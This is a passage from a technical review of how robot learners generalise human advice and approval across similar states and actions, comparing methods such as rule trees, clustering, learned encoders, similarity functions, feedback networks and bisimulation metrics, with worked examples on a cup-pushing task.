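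Giving the learner a memory reduced the trainer's recommendations from 134,590 per run to 255. At one recommendation per second, that reduces the trainer's work from about 37 hours to about four minutes. Part of this reduction comes from the set-up, because the simulated trainer never advised a learner with a memory twice about the same cell, and there were only 400 cells.

Bignold and colleagues also stored approvals and disapprovals, which the robot reused as extra reward. In the human trial, people's judgements of past actions were correct only 48.5 per cent of the time, far less often than their recommendations. Delay may be one reason, since a judgement can arrive when the car is already doing something else. With C at 0.485, an approval would count very slightly against the action in the policy shaping formula. Yet a learner that stored such judgements learned faster than an unassisted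 one. Bignold and colleagues attribute this to the fading, which explains why the wrong judgements did no lasting harm but not why they helped.

### Rules supplied by the trainer

With a lookup table, the trainer has to comment on every cell, so Bignold and colleagues also let the trainer give advice as a rule with a condition, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right". Two states then count as similar if the same rule applies to both.

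The robot organises its rules using ripple-down rules, a technique from the 1980s for building expert systems. The rules form a tree in which each new rule is an exception or an alternative to an older one. The robot stores each rule with the state that prompted it, called the cornerstone case. When the trainer disagrees with an action based on an old rule, the robot displays that rule's cornerstone case next to the current state. The trainer only has to name a difference between the two and recommend a different action.

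Suppose the goal on the cup table is partway along the northern edge, and the trainer's first rule is to always push north. When the cup reaches the northern edge west of the goal, the robot proposes to push north and the trainer objects. The cornerstone case is an interior square, so the trainer adds an exception to push east when the cup is on the northern edge and west of the goal. A matching exception covers the other side. These three rules give good advice on all 47 squares other than the goal, whereas a lookup table would need 47 entries. But until the trainer adds the exceptions, the first rule recommends pushing the cup off the table from seven squares.

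In the mountain car task, two rules cover all 400 cells: accelerate to the right if the car is moving right, and to the left otherwise. A trainer using rules spoke twice per run, while a trainer filling in the table spoke 254 times, and the learners performed about equally well. The second task was a simulated car with eight obstacle sensors and nine possible speeds, for a total of 2,304 states. The trainer using rules spoke twice and the trainer filling in the table spoke 232 times, again with similar results. The learner followed the rules with a probability that faded over time, as it did for table entries.

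These counts overstate the saving in effort. The simulated trainer began with a finished set of rules, while a person has to think of them, and Bignold and colleagues did not measure how long this takes. Advice on only part of the task could also do harm: when the trainer advised only at the bottom of the valley, the learner ended up worse than with no advice, whether the advice came as rules or as table entries. Bignold and colleagues suspect that the advice faded too slowly.

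Rules also need features that a person can name. The simulated car had a sensor for "obstacle on the left", but a robot that receives only pixels has no such feature to use in a rule.

### Clusters of states

*Towards a Broad-Persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2023) presents Broad-Persistent Advising (BPA), which groups states automatically using K-means clustering. K-means places k centres among a sample of states, assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. BPA then stores advice as pairs, each containing a cluster and an action. In a new state, the robot finds the nearest centre and looks up the advice for that cluster.

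Nguyen and colleagues chose k, the number of clusters, using the elbow method. They computed the total squared distance between states and their cluster centres for one to nine clusters and looked for the bend in the curve, after which adding a cluster reduces the total only slightly. With 50,000 states from each task, the bend was at three clusters for Cart-Pole, where a cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright, and at four for a simulated household robot that had to reach a corner of a room without collisions. The robot's state was a colour image made up of 12,288 numbers.

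The elbow method measures how compactly the clusters describe the data, regardless of which action is right in each state. Four clusters on the cup table would be blocks of roughly three by four squares, with half of each block's squares on the edge of the table. Advice to push towards the edge from one square away would then also apply on the edge itself.

Another problem in Cart-Pole is that the state variables have different scales. The cart's position can vary by 4.8 units before the episode ends, but the pole's angle by only about 0.52 radians. Over their full ranges, position therefore adds about 84 times as much to the squared distance as the angle does. Nguyen and colleagues don't describe putting the variables on a common scale, and unless they did, the clusters hardly depend on which way the pole is leaning.

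If each cluster holds one action, the memory in Cart-Pole has three entries. The paper does not explain what happens when the trainer recommends different actions in the same cluster, which must happen often when balancing a pole. If new advice replaces old, the stored entry is the trainer's latest recommendation for that cluster. Since the realistic trainer gave advice on nearly half of all steps, that recommendation was usually only a step or two old.

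BPA also makes the robot drop old advice quickly. The probability of following it starts at 80 per cent, as before, but falls by 5 per cent per step instead of per episode. If it returns to 80 per cent at the start of each episode, and each reduction is a multiplication by 0.95, the robot follows stored advice on about eight steps per episode. An earlier version of the work, *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2021), gives the reason. With so few clusters, the robot can keep advice for only a few steps, and keeping it for longer would lead to many wrong actions. (The pseudocode in both versions has a different rule, under which the robot consults its memory only when it would otherwise have tried a random action.)

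Over five runs in Cart-Pole, the realistic trainer's learner averaged 183.65 points with BPA and 178.9 without it, a gain of under 3 per cent. It also reached its final level about 100 episodes earlier with BPA. The household robot averaged 616 points with BPA and 451 without it, a gain of 37 per cent. The robot lost 100 points for each collision and earned 1,000 for reaching the goal, so the difference of 165 points could mean one or two fewer collisions per episode, or reaching the goal in about one more episode out of six. Nguyen and colleagues don't report collisions separately.

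With a trainer who was right 47.4 per cent of the time, the Cart-Pole learner failed with or without BPA. The paper attributes the failure to an accuracy of 23.7 per cent, but that figure is how often the trainer gave advice. Cart-Pole has only two actions, so following this trainer's advice was slightly worse than choosing at random, and no way of storing it could have helped.

K-means assigns every state to its nearest cluster centre, however far away, so unlike a lookup table it always finds a match. Once the trainer has given advice in each cluster, the robot has advice for every possible state, including states unlike any it has seen. Cruz, Bignold and colleagues (2022), in *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, suggest letting the robot act on stored advice without consulting the trainer, but only if the model that generalises between states is good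 enough, and they give no test for whether it is.

### Encodings learned from a teacher

The most recent method, Encoder BPA, replaces the clusters with a neural network (Liang and Cruz, 2026, *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*). Before the robot starts learning, the researchers record how a teacher, another network that has already learned the task, performs it. They then train an encoder to turn the last 16 states into a list of numbers, the latent representation, from which a small additional network predicts the teacher's next action. The encoder is either an LSTM, an established type of network for sequences, or Mamba, a newer type. After training, they discard the small network and keep the encoder fixed.

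Histories that lead the teacher to similar actions should therefore receive similar encodings. Whenever the trainer gives advice during learning, the robot follows it and stores the current encoding with the recommended action. When the trainer is silent, retrieval works as follows:

1. The robot encodes its last 16 states as z.
2. It compares z with every stored encoding zᵢ by cosine similarity, (z · zᵢ) / (|z| × |zᵢ|). This is 1 if the two point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and 0 if they are at right angles.
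3. It keeps the memories whose similarity is above a threshold τ and takes the top five.
4. If actions are discrete, the five vote. If actions are continuous, the robot averages them.
5. It rejects the result if the five disagree too much. In a vote, the winning action needs at least a share δ of the votes. For an average, the mean distance between the actions must be below δ.
6. If the result passes, the robot follows it with a probability equal to the average of the five memories' reuse probabilities. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

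Liang and Cruz set δ to 0.5 in all their main experiments. They set τ to 0.95 for Cart-Pole, to 0.97 for a simulated four-legged walker, and to 0.995 for a pendulum task, which correspond to angles of about 18, 14 and 6 degrees between encodings. The reuse probability again starts at 80 per cent but falls more slowly than in BPA, at a rate they do not report.

### A worked retrieval

This example uses an encoding of two numbers, though real encodings are longer. Suppose the robot is balancing a pole, its current encoding is (4, 3), and it has eight memories.

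| Stored encoding | Cosine similarity to (4, 3) | Advice | Reuse probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | 1.000 | left | 0.8 |
| (3, 2) | 0.998 | left | 0.7 |
| (5, 3) | 0.995 | right | 0.6 |
| (1, 1) | 0.990 | left | 0.5 |
| (2, 1) | 0.984 | right | 0.4 |
| (3, 4) | 0.960 | right | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | 0.800 | right | 0.7 |
| (0, 1) | 0.600 | left | 0.6 |

For the memory (1, 1), the similarity is (4 × 1 + 3 × 1) / (5 × 1.414), or 0.990. Six memories have similarities above the threshold of 0.95, and the five most similar are in the first five rows. Left wins the vote three to two, a share of 0.6, which is above 0.5. The five reuse probabilities average 0.6, so the robot pushes left with probability 0.6 and otherwise follows its own policy.

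In this task the consistency check can't reject anything. With five votes and two actions, one action always gets at least three votes, so its share is never below 0.6.

The check matters more when actions are continuous, as in the pendulum task, where the robot applies a force between −3 and 3. If three memories recommend −1.5 and two recommend +1.5, the average is −0.3. The mean distance of the five forces from this average is 1.44, so the robot rejects it. (Liang and Cruz don't specify what the distance is measured from, so this example assumes the average.) But if the forces are −0.4 and +0.4, the average is −0.08 and the mean distance is 0.38, so the robot accepts it. The robot then applies almost no force, although every memory recommended a force of 0.4 in one direction or the other.

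### Reuse counts and learning speed

Liang and Cruz compared the methods on four simulated tasks. In Cart-Pole, the robot chooses between two actions. The pendulum task is similar but uses a continuous force. The third task is to control a walker called Ant, which has 105 state variables and eight leg torques. The fourth uses the same walker but hides its forward and sideways velocity from the learner. The trainer gave advice on half of all steps and always passed on the teacher's action exactly. The table gives the average number of times each method supplied stored advice.

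| Method | Cart-Pole | Pendulum | Ant | Ant, velocity hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clusters (BPA) | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| Encoder BPA, LSTM | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Encoder BPA, Mamba | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

The first row shows that exact matching does not work when states are continuous. The lookup table worked for Bignold and colleagues because they had first divided the mountain car's states into 400 cells.

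The other rows are weak evidence of whether the advice was right, because they count every action the memory supplies, good or bad. For Ant, the elbow method chose only two clusters, so BPA almost always had advice to offer and has the highest count in that column. Yet Liang and Cruz found that learning sped up more with Encoder BPA, which supplied advice less often. The counts also depend on how quickly advice fades. Advice fades more slowly in Encoder BPA than in the original BPA, which may explain some of Encoder BPA's lead in Cart-Pole and the pendulum task.

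Learning speed is better evidence. Encoder BPA improved early learning in all four tasks, over nine runs per condition. The improvement was greatest for the walker with hidden velocity, plausibly because 16 past states contain information about speed that a single state lacks. The encoder also had a longer history than the learner, which saw only the last four observations in that task.

Stored advice could reduce performance later in training. In the pendulum task, rewards fell in later episodes, which Liang and Cruz attribute to averaging unsuitable advice. When they lowered the similarity threshold for Ant, the robot reused more advice and learned faster at first, but failed to converge. Bignold and colleagues' learner that always obeyed its lookup table also improved early and failed later, because its advice was wrong. In Ant, the trainer passed on the teacher's actions faithfully, so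 it is more likely that the robot applied good advice in the wrong states.

The method is also sensitive to the other threshold, δ. Tightening it from 0.5 to 0.3 for Ant sharply reduced reuse and made learning worse. Liang and Cruz conclude that each new task may need its own search for suitable values. This search takes computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot each unsuitable value could cause a series of bad movements.

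In a further test on Ant, the trainer was right 90 per cent of the time, and the errors hurt Encoder BPA as they did the other methods. For Ant, the robot averages the torques from five memories, so each wrong memory shifts the result by a fifth of its own error. If each memory is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, at least one of the five is wrong 41 per cent of the time. A majority vote would remove most errors of this kind, because three or more of the five memories are wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

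However, errors are often not independent, and then voting does not help either. In *The Consensus Paradox* (Mesto and Cruz, 2026), which Liang and Cruz cite for their vote, four expert teachers guided a learner through a grid in which the goal moved. The methods with the highest agreement among teachers succeeded 32.3 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 34.5 per cent from picking a teacher at random, because the voting gave weight to outdated expertise. Likewise, if somebody moves the cup's goal to the other side of the table, the five closest memories may all give the same wrong direction.

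### What the encoder learns from the teacher

Unlike the other methods, Encoder BPA used an encoder trained on the teacher's own actions. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from this additional supervision. As evidence that the encodings are reliable, they report that the more similar two encodings are, the closer the teacher's actions tend to be. The rank correlations between encoding similarity and action distance range from −0.82 to −0.99, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. But they trained the encoder to predict those actions, so the correlations are mainly evidence that the training worked.

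It would have been useful to compare retrieval with the small network that they discarded. That network predicts the teacher's action from the encoding, so the robot could have used its prediction whenever the trainer was silent, without storing past advice. If that had worked as well as retrieval, the benefit would come from copying the teacher rather than from storing advice.

Pre-training is a serious obstacle when the trainer is human. Liang and Cruz trained each teacher network for 5,000 episodes and could then record as many of its actions as they liked. A person would have to demonstrate the task at length before the robot could measure similarity at all, even though the measure is meant to let the robot learn from little feedback. An encoder that learns from the effects of actions, as in methods based on bisimulation, would not need these demonstrations.

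The encoder also learns only whether the teacher would take the same action in two states. This kind of similarity suits advice but not necessarily approval. Suppose the goal is on the northern edge of the cup table, and the teacher pushes east both from an interior square southwest of the goal and from the edge square north of that interior square. The encoder has reason to treat the two squares as similar, and advice to push east is right in both. But a person may also approve of a push north from the interior square, since it brings the cup closer to the goal. If the robot extended that approval to the edge square and pushed north there, the cup would fall off the table.

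### Simulated trainers and real ones

In all these experiments, programs gave the advice. Krening and Feigh, in *Newtonian Action Advice*, object more generally that researchers often test such methods with simulated feedback and look mainly at learning speed, which leaves out matters such as the person's frustration. In the Cart-Pole experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, the realistic trainer gave about 41,000 recommendations per run, which would take a person more than eleven hours at one per second. The number was about the same with and without BPA because Nguyen and colleagues kept the rate of advice the same in order to compare the two. Their results therefore show that a robot can learn somewhat more from the same amount of advice, but not that it could manage with less.

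In simulation, "accuracy" also means only agreement with the teacher network, so a trainer with 100 per cent accuracy repeats exactly what the teacher would do, even if the teacher is mediocre. For the walker with hidden velocity, the teacher's advice counted as perfectly accurate even though the teacher earned only about 1,400 points per episode on its own, compared with about 2,500 when the original Ant teacher was helping it.

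None of the experiments tested a robot in a state unlike any it has advice for, where a wrong action is dangerous. If a robot using a lookup table, rules or an encoder finds no match, it returns to its own policy, which may include random actions. A robot using clusters follows the advice of the nearest cluster. In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández combine reuse of an old policy and advice from a teacher with a risk function that rises the further a state is from those the robot knows. They restrict the method to problems in which the robot's behaviour changes reasonably smoothly from one state to the next, which is not the case at the edge of the cup table.

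## Extending approval to actions never tried

On the cup table, the robot has only four pushes and soon tries each of them somewhere, so approval of a push east has an obvious counterpart on every other square. An arm that can push in any direction and over any distance has too many possible pushes to try them all. If a person approves of a 10-centimetre push due east, the robot's next push might be 9.7 centimetres long and point two degrees further north. Under exact matching, that push has no feedback, even if the cup is back on the same spot. The tally Δ in the policy shaping formula is then zero for nearly every action the robot considers, even in states that a person has taught thoroughly.

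Designers often avoid the problem by dividing the range of commands into a few fixed actions, but this works badly for machines with many joints. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, list commercial robot hands with up to 20 separately driven joints. With ten levels per joint, a 20-joint hand has 10^20 possible commands in a single state. They also report that Ben Amor and colleagues needed only five dimensions to describe the relevant grasps, which would leave 10^5 commands. This reduction already involves a similarity judgement, because it treats commands that differ only in the discarded dimensions as the same action.

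Whether two actions are alike also depends on the state. When the cup is in the middle of the table, pushing it 10 centimetres has nearly the same effect as pushing it 11. If the cup stands 10.5 centimetres from the edge, the longer push knocks it off.

### Spreading one lesson over many pairs

The most direct remedy is for a designer to write down which state-action pairs are alike. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, call this approach SASS, for State Action Similarity Solutions. The robot learns from reward, as in Q-learning, and the human contribution is a similarity function σ. For any two pairs, σ gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far the designer expects them to bring similar long-term reward. After each action, the robot computes δ, the error in brackets in the Q-learning rule, and then corrects every pair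 (s̃, ã) that has some similarity to the one it has just tried:

Q(s̃, ã) ← Q(s̃, ã) + α × σ(s, a, s̃, ã) × δ

A pair has a similarity of 1 to itself, so its own entry changes exactly as in Q-learning.

With the same settings as before, the first time the cup falls from the northern edge, the entry for the push that caused the fall drops from zero to −12.5. If the designer has assigned an eastward push on the eastern edge a similarity of 0.8 to this one, the entry for the eastward push drops to 0.8 × (−12.5), or −10. Its probability then falls from 0.25 to less than one in a billion, so the robot avoids a push it has never made. If the cup kept falling from the first square, the two entries would approach −125 and −100.

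A mistaken similarity affects behaviour as much as a correct one. Suppose the designer has also given a similarity of 0.5 to the same push north made one square further south, because the squares are neighbours. That entry drops to −6.25 and the probability of the push drops to about one in a million, although the push is harmless and may be needed to reach a goal on the northern edge. Because the robot then hardly ever tries the push, it has little chance to correct the entry.

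The same rule could spread approvals. Each comment would then raise or lower the tally Δ of every similar pair by σ, instead of changing the tally of a single pair by 1.

The published accounts of SASS differ on what a fixed similarity function guarantees in the long run. *Speeding up Tabular Reinforcement Learning Using State-Action Similarities*, by Rosenfeld, Taylor and Kraus, states only that the learned policy will be near-optimal, with its quality depending on how accurate the similarities are. *Leveraging Human Knowledge in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, by the same three researchers, states that the policy will be optimal, as does the 2018 paper. Both guarantees, like that of ordinary Q-learning, assume that the robot keeps trying every action in every state, including every push that drops the cup.

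### A study with 51 designers

Rosenfeld and colleagues recruited 48 computer science students and three experts to test whether programmers can write useful similarity functions. They compared these functions with two established ways of building knowledge into a learner. Abstraction merges states that the designer regards as equivalent, and reward shaping adds small bonuses for behaviour the designer wants to encourage. The students had 45 minutes per method, with a week between methods.

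Sixteen students worked on a simulated two-player football game with about 41,000 state-action pairs. Learners using the students' similarity functions won an average of 68.2 per cent of test games during training, compared with 60.8 per cent for plain Q-learning and 42.7 per cent for learners using abstraction. After training, the similarity learners' lead over plain Q-learning was only two percentage points (74.5 against 72.5 per cent). Both of the students' versions, similarity and abstraction, included a simple form of reward shaping. If the plain learner lacked it, some of the lead may be due to the shaping.

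The other 32 students also tried reward shaping. Half of them worked on Pursuit, in which two predators chase a prey across a 20 by 20 grid with about 46 million state-action pairs. Rosenfeld and colleagues then combined each student's similarity function with their reward shaping. The table gives the average number of turns needed to catch the prey, so lower is better.

| Method | During training | After training | Designs that beat plain Q-learning during training |
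|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 144 | 36.1 | – |
| Abstraction | 132 | 54.9 | 4 of 16 |
| Similarity | 110 | 33.0 | 14 of 16 |
| Reward shaping | 45 | 25.5 | 15 of 16 |
| Shaping and similarity | 37 | 28.6 | 14 of 16 |

Similarity helped, but shaping helped far more. Most students' shaping simply rewarded moves towards the prey. Adding similarity to shaping cut the average during training by another 16.5 per cent, though the combination finished slightly worse than shaping alone. The combined learner's performance depended almost entirely on the student's shaping, and its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the shaping-only learner and 0.23 with those of the similarity-only learner. Students also rated the mental effort of writing similarity functions at 71, compared with 44 for shaping.

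The remaining students worked on a version of the game Super Mario with over 100 billion state-action pairs. Of their 16 similarity functions, 13 failed to improve on plain Q-learning, as did 11 of the 16 shaping functions. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the time limit. When an expert spent about two and a half hours on a similarity function for Mario, the agent learned faster than with a standard abstraction, though shaping was faster still. The students nevertheless rated similarity as the most suitable method for this game, at 8.3 out of 10, so a designer's feeling that a similarity measure suits a task is evidently poor evidence that it does. Even the expert on Pursuit had to remove the plausible assumption that rotating the board changes nothing, because it made the combined learner worse.

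The kinds of similarity people chose also limit how well the method handles new actions. In the football game, half of the students treated positions as similar if both players had moved a few squares together. This leaves the action unchanged, so it doesn't help with an action the robot has never tried anywhere. Comparing effects does help. In Mario, walking right into a gap and running right into it end the same way, so one fall gives information about both actions. Nine of the 16 students on Pursuit used effects in this way, and other methods compute such matches from consequences without a designer.

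The study measured learning speed, which favours shaping. A similarity function can lower the value of a push the robot has never made, whereas shaping changes the robot's estimate of an action only after the robot has tried it or experienced what follows from it. On a table with real edges, this advantage of similarity functions could matter more than a faster start, but the study did not test it.

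### Placing actions by what they do

Comparing thousands of actions by hand is impractical, so *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) describes a learner that infers similarities between actions from their effects. The learner first acts at random and records which action led from each state to the next. It then trains one network to compress the states before and after an action into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and another to recover the action from the embedding. Actions that change the state in similar ways tend to have embeddings that are close together. To choose an action, the learner picks a point among the embeddings and carries out the corresponding action. When an action earns a reward, the learner becomes more likely to pick nearby points, and therefore similar actions.

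Chandak and colleagues simulated a robot in a maze with 12 actuators around its body, each either on or off, giving 4,096 possible actions. Switching on two opposite actuators moves the robot nowhere, so very different commands can have nearly the same effect. A standard learner got worse as the number of actions grew from 16 to 4,096, while the learner with embeddings did well throughout. They also simulated two recommendation tasks from user logs, with 1,498 video tutorials and 1,843 software tools as the actions. Learners with embeddings earned up to twice as much reward as standard ones in one task and up to three times as much in the other.

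This kind of embedding has two weaknesses for a robot pushing a cup. It gives an action the same place in every state, so it would put pushes of 10 and 11 centimetres side by side even when only one of them makes the cup fall. The learner also has to try an action before it can place that action in the embedding.

Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the second weakness by supplying separate recordings of each action. Their learner solves physics puzzles by placing tools, such as trampolines and conveyor belts, so that a ball reaches a goal. For each of 2,111 tools, it had recordings of how a test ball behaved around it, and a network turned these recordings into a description of the tool. A second network then scored each description together with the current state. In one puzzle, a learner trained from scratch on new tools needed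 about 3 million steps to match how well the already trained learner could use them immediately. The trained learner's performance declined gradually as the new tools became less like the old ones.

Jain and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which picked the best familiar tool and substituted the most similar new one. This worked well in training but poorly with new tools. They explain that similarity in general behaviour does not correspond to what matters for the task. A robot that extends approval to whichever action behaves most like an approved one would run the same risk.

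If an action is already a set of numbers, such as a length and a direction, a kernel can compare actions directly. *Generalized Reinforcement Learning* (Chiu and Huber, 2022) applies kernels to whole state-action pairs and predicts the value of a new pair from the values of similar stored ones, so the robot can score an action before trying it.

Suppose a person has approved a 10-centimetre push once, and the designer uses a Gaussian kernel with σ equal to two centimetres. From the same spot, pushes of 9 and 11 centimetres both have a similarity of 0.88 to the approved one. With C at 0.9, the policy shaping formula gives each a 0.87 probability of being good. If the cup is 10.5 centimetres from the edge, the 11-centimetre push drops it. The kernel treats longer and shorter pushes alike, although only the longer ones risk dropping the cup.

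### Feedback models with one output per action

A robot can train a neural network on people's comments and use the network's predictions wherever nobody has commented, instead of comparing pairs explicitly. Early models of this kind generalised mainly across states because they had a separate output for each action on a fixed list.

In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), nine people each trained a learner on the Atari game Bowling for 15 minutes. Each state was the last two screens, or 51,200 numbers. Before the training, a network learned to compress screens to 100 numbers and restore them. A smaller network then predicted how the trainer would rate each of the game's four actions, and the learner took the one with the highest predicted rating, ignoring the game's own points. Because people react late, each rating applied to everything the learner had done between 0.2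 and 4 seconds earlier. Trainers gave about 1,000 ratings per session, and after seven minutes the learners on average scored higher than their trainers did at the game. Standard deep reinforcement learning learned nothing useful in 15 minutes.

*FRESH* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) instead adds the predicted verdicts to the game's reward as a bonus. The researchers warned that a network produces an output for any input, however unfamiliar, and that this could mislead the learner. They therefore trained ten versions of the final layers on different samples of the human feedback, and the learner ignored the prediction when the ten disagreed too much. FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21.4 per cent more than a human expert, and matched the expert in a skiing game. With a single version of the final layers, the Bowling average fell below the expert's.

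The check for disagreement contains a similarity measure, probably unintentionally, because it treats actions as more similar when they are closer together in the list of actions. Xiao and colleagues represent each version's preferred action by its number in this list and calculate the standard deviation of these numbers. Suppose the numbering follows the order in which they list the Bowling actions: no action, up, down, fire. If five versions prefer "up" and five prefer "down", the standard deviation is 0.53, which is under the limit of 1, so the learner accepts the prediction even though the moves are opposite. If they are split evenly between "no action" and "fire", the standard deviation is 1.58 and the learner rejects the prediction.

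Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021) replaced the tally Δ with a network in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, estimates the probability that each action is right in the current state. As in the original method, the robot multiplies these estimates by the probabilities from its reward learning. They tested it on a simulated two-joint arm with continuous states but only five actions, and a program acted as the teacher. The table compares the total reward with that of a learner without feedback.

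| Share of feedback that is correct | Deep Policy Shaping compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16% more |
| 75% | 4% more (not significant) |
| 60% | 2% less (not significant) |

Wei and colleagues averaged these results over 100 random settings of the algorithm, because searching for good settings would be impractical when people train a real robot.

A network has no neutral default like the 0.5 that the original formula gives to actions without comments. It may output 0.9 in a state far from any that a person has judged, and that number alone doesn't show whether it is based on many comments or none. Because these networks have one output per action, they also cannot score a new action. A sixth arm movement would need a new output and new comments, and a continuous command would need infinitely many outputs.

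### Feedback models that take the action as an input

If the action goes into the network together with the state, the network can judge any command. *CueLearner* works this way. From labels that give relative feedback, such as "more to the left", Schiavi and colleagues train a network φ to predict the correction for any state and action, and the robot applies it repeatedly:

a ← a + φ(s, a)

The robot stops adjusting its action when the corrections become small or after a maximum number of rounds. For a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal, the labels stood for steps of 20 degrees. If the robot proposes a heading 60 degrees too far to the left, an accurate model shifts the heading 20 degrees to the right three times and then makes no more corrections. The person may never have judged any of these headings in that state.

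Schiavi and colleagues combined the model with off-policy deep reinforcement learning, which can learn from actions the learner did not choose. In every second training episode, the robot carried out the corrected actions. With 350 to 500 labels, it learned to reach the goal, which it failed to do without guidance. With simple verdicts of good or bad, it needed almost ten times as many labels. In a billiards task, 500 to 1,000 labels reduced the training steps by about a third, and achieving the same gain with simple verdicts took five times as many labels.

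A program gave the labels in these comparisons. In a final test, the researchers themselves gave 500 labels in less than 40 minutes. The robot learned in simulation and then walked through real obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

The same model can also adjust a robot that has finished learning. With about 500 labels, the simulated robot passed obstacles on the side the user preferred in 96 per cent of cases, up from 48 per cent, and reached its goal as often as before. But Schiavi and colleagues point out that each correction takes the action further from the labelled ones, which makes the model's predictions less reliable. They collect new labels on the corrected actions and limit how far the model may change an action.

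The limit mattered when researchers tried to adapt the robot to a simulated building with doorways and narrow corridors, which was very different from the places where it had learned.

| Source of corrections | Largest change | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68% | 4% |
| Feedback model | 60° | 65% | 8% |
| Feedback model | 180° | 61% | 21% |
| Route planner | 60° | 73% | 3% |
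| Route planner | 180° | 93% | 3% |

The planner's results show that good corrections existed, but they were often larger than 60 degrees. The feedback model did not learn them, and when it was allowed to make large changes, the robot collided five times as often as with no corrections. Schiavi and colleagues conclude that the method suits small, local adjustments. This is a serious restriction for a robot that nobody is watching, because the model still outputs a correction when the right action is far from anything a person has labelled.

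### The similarity measure inside a network

A feedback model generalises by similarity even though nobody has defined one for it. When a comment on one pair (s, a) changes the network's weights, its predictions for other pairs change too. For a small training step, the change is approximately

change in f(s̃, ã) ≈ η × e × ( g(s̃, ã) · g(s, a) )

Here f is the predicted verdict, η is the learning rate, and e is the difference between the comment and the prediction. The list g(s, a) records how strongly each weight affects the prediction for that pair. The equation has the same form as the SASS update, but with the product of the two lists, called the neural tangent kernel, in place of σ.

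A very simple model shows how odd the resulting similarities can be. Suppose it predicts approval of a push towards the edge as w₀ + w₁u + w₂v, where u is the cup's distance from the edge and v is the length of the push, both in units of 10 centimetres. The list g is then (1, u, v). A person approves of a 10-centimetre push made 50 centimetres from the edge, where g is (1, 5, 1). The product of this list with itself is 1 + 25 + 1, or 27. For the same push made 100 centimetres from the edge, the product is 52, so the person's approval raises that prediction almost twice as much as the prediction for the push they approved. For the same push made 5 centimetres from the edge, which drops the cup, the product is 4.5, so the approval raises that prediction too, by a sixth as much as for the approved push.

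In a deep network, the product also depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and all earlier training, and it changes as training continues. Earlier choices can affect it in ways unrelated to approval. In Deep TAMER, for example, the compressing network was trained to restore screens pixel by pixel, which favours preserving whatever fills many pixels, whether or not a trainer would care about it. A designer can read a SASS function and object to a line in it, and encoder retrieval at least keeps the stored advice that led to an action. A feedback model outputs only a score, so finding which comments produced it takes a separate analysis.

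Reward models for language models apply the same idea on a much larger scale. Such a model takes a prompt (the state) and a response (the action) and outputs a score learned from people's judgements, usually of which of two responses is better. People have judged almost none of the responses it scores in use. In *reWordBench* (2025), Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues altered the inputs of leading reward models in ways that should not affect which response is better, for example by paraphrasing them. Even minor changes made the models much less accurate, and some then picked the better response less often than random guessing would. By the models' implicit measure of similarity, two wordings of the same answer could be far apart. Wu and colleagues made part of this measure explicit by training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one difficult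 set of test cases.

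## Measuring similarity by consequences

A square on the edge of the cup table and its inner neighbour are one push apart, but an outward push loses 125 points from the edge square and 1 point from the inner one. A metric based on position therefore groups the two squares that the robot most needs to tell apart. A behavioural metric instead compares what happens after each action. In principle, the robot can gather this information by acting and recording the results, without comments from a person.

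### The bisimulation metric

Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. This is all or nothing, so a small error in an estimated probability can separate two states that behave almost identically. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced it with a distance that changes gradually. In its common form, the distance is

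d(s, t) = max over a of ( |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ × W( P(s, a), P(t, a) ) )

R is the reward, P(s, a) is the set of probabilities for the next state, and W is the transport distance between two such sets. Ferns and colleagues also scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and weight each term. Because the metric takes the maximum over actions, two states count as different if even one action has different consequences in them.

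The transport distance W treats each probability as a heap of sand on a state. It is the least work needed to turn one arrangement of heaps into the other, where moving an amount p from state u to state v takes p × d(u, v) work. Suppose a push leaves the cup on square X with probability 0.8 and on square Y with probability 0.2, while the same push from elsewhere gives 0.5 and 0.5. The least work comes from moving 0.3 from X to Y, so if X and Y are 10 apart, the transport distance is 3. When every push has only one possible outcome, W is the distance between the two squares where the cup ends up.

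The definition is circular, since W depends on d. Ferns and colleagues prove that it has a solution, which a computer can find by setting all distances to zero and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so when γ is 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to about 1 per cent of its initial value or less.

### A row of three squares

Suppose a row has three squares, called inner, middle and edge, and the robot can push the cup outward or inward. A wall behind the inner square stops the cup, so an inward push there doesn't move it. Every push loses 1 point, except that an outward push from the edge loses 125 and ends the attempt with the cup on the floor. There is no goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

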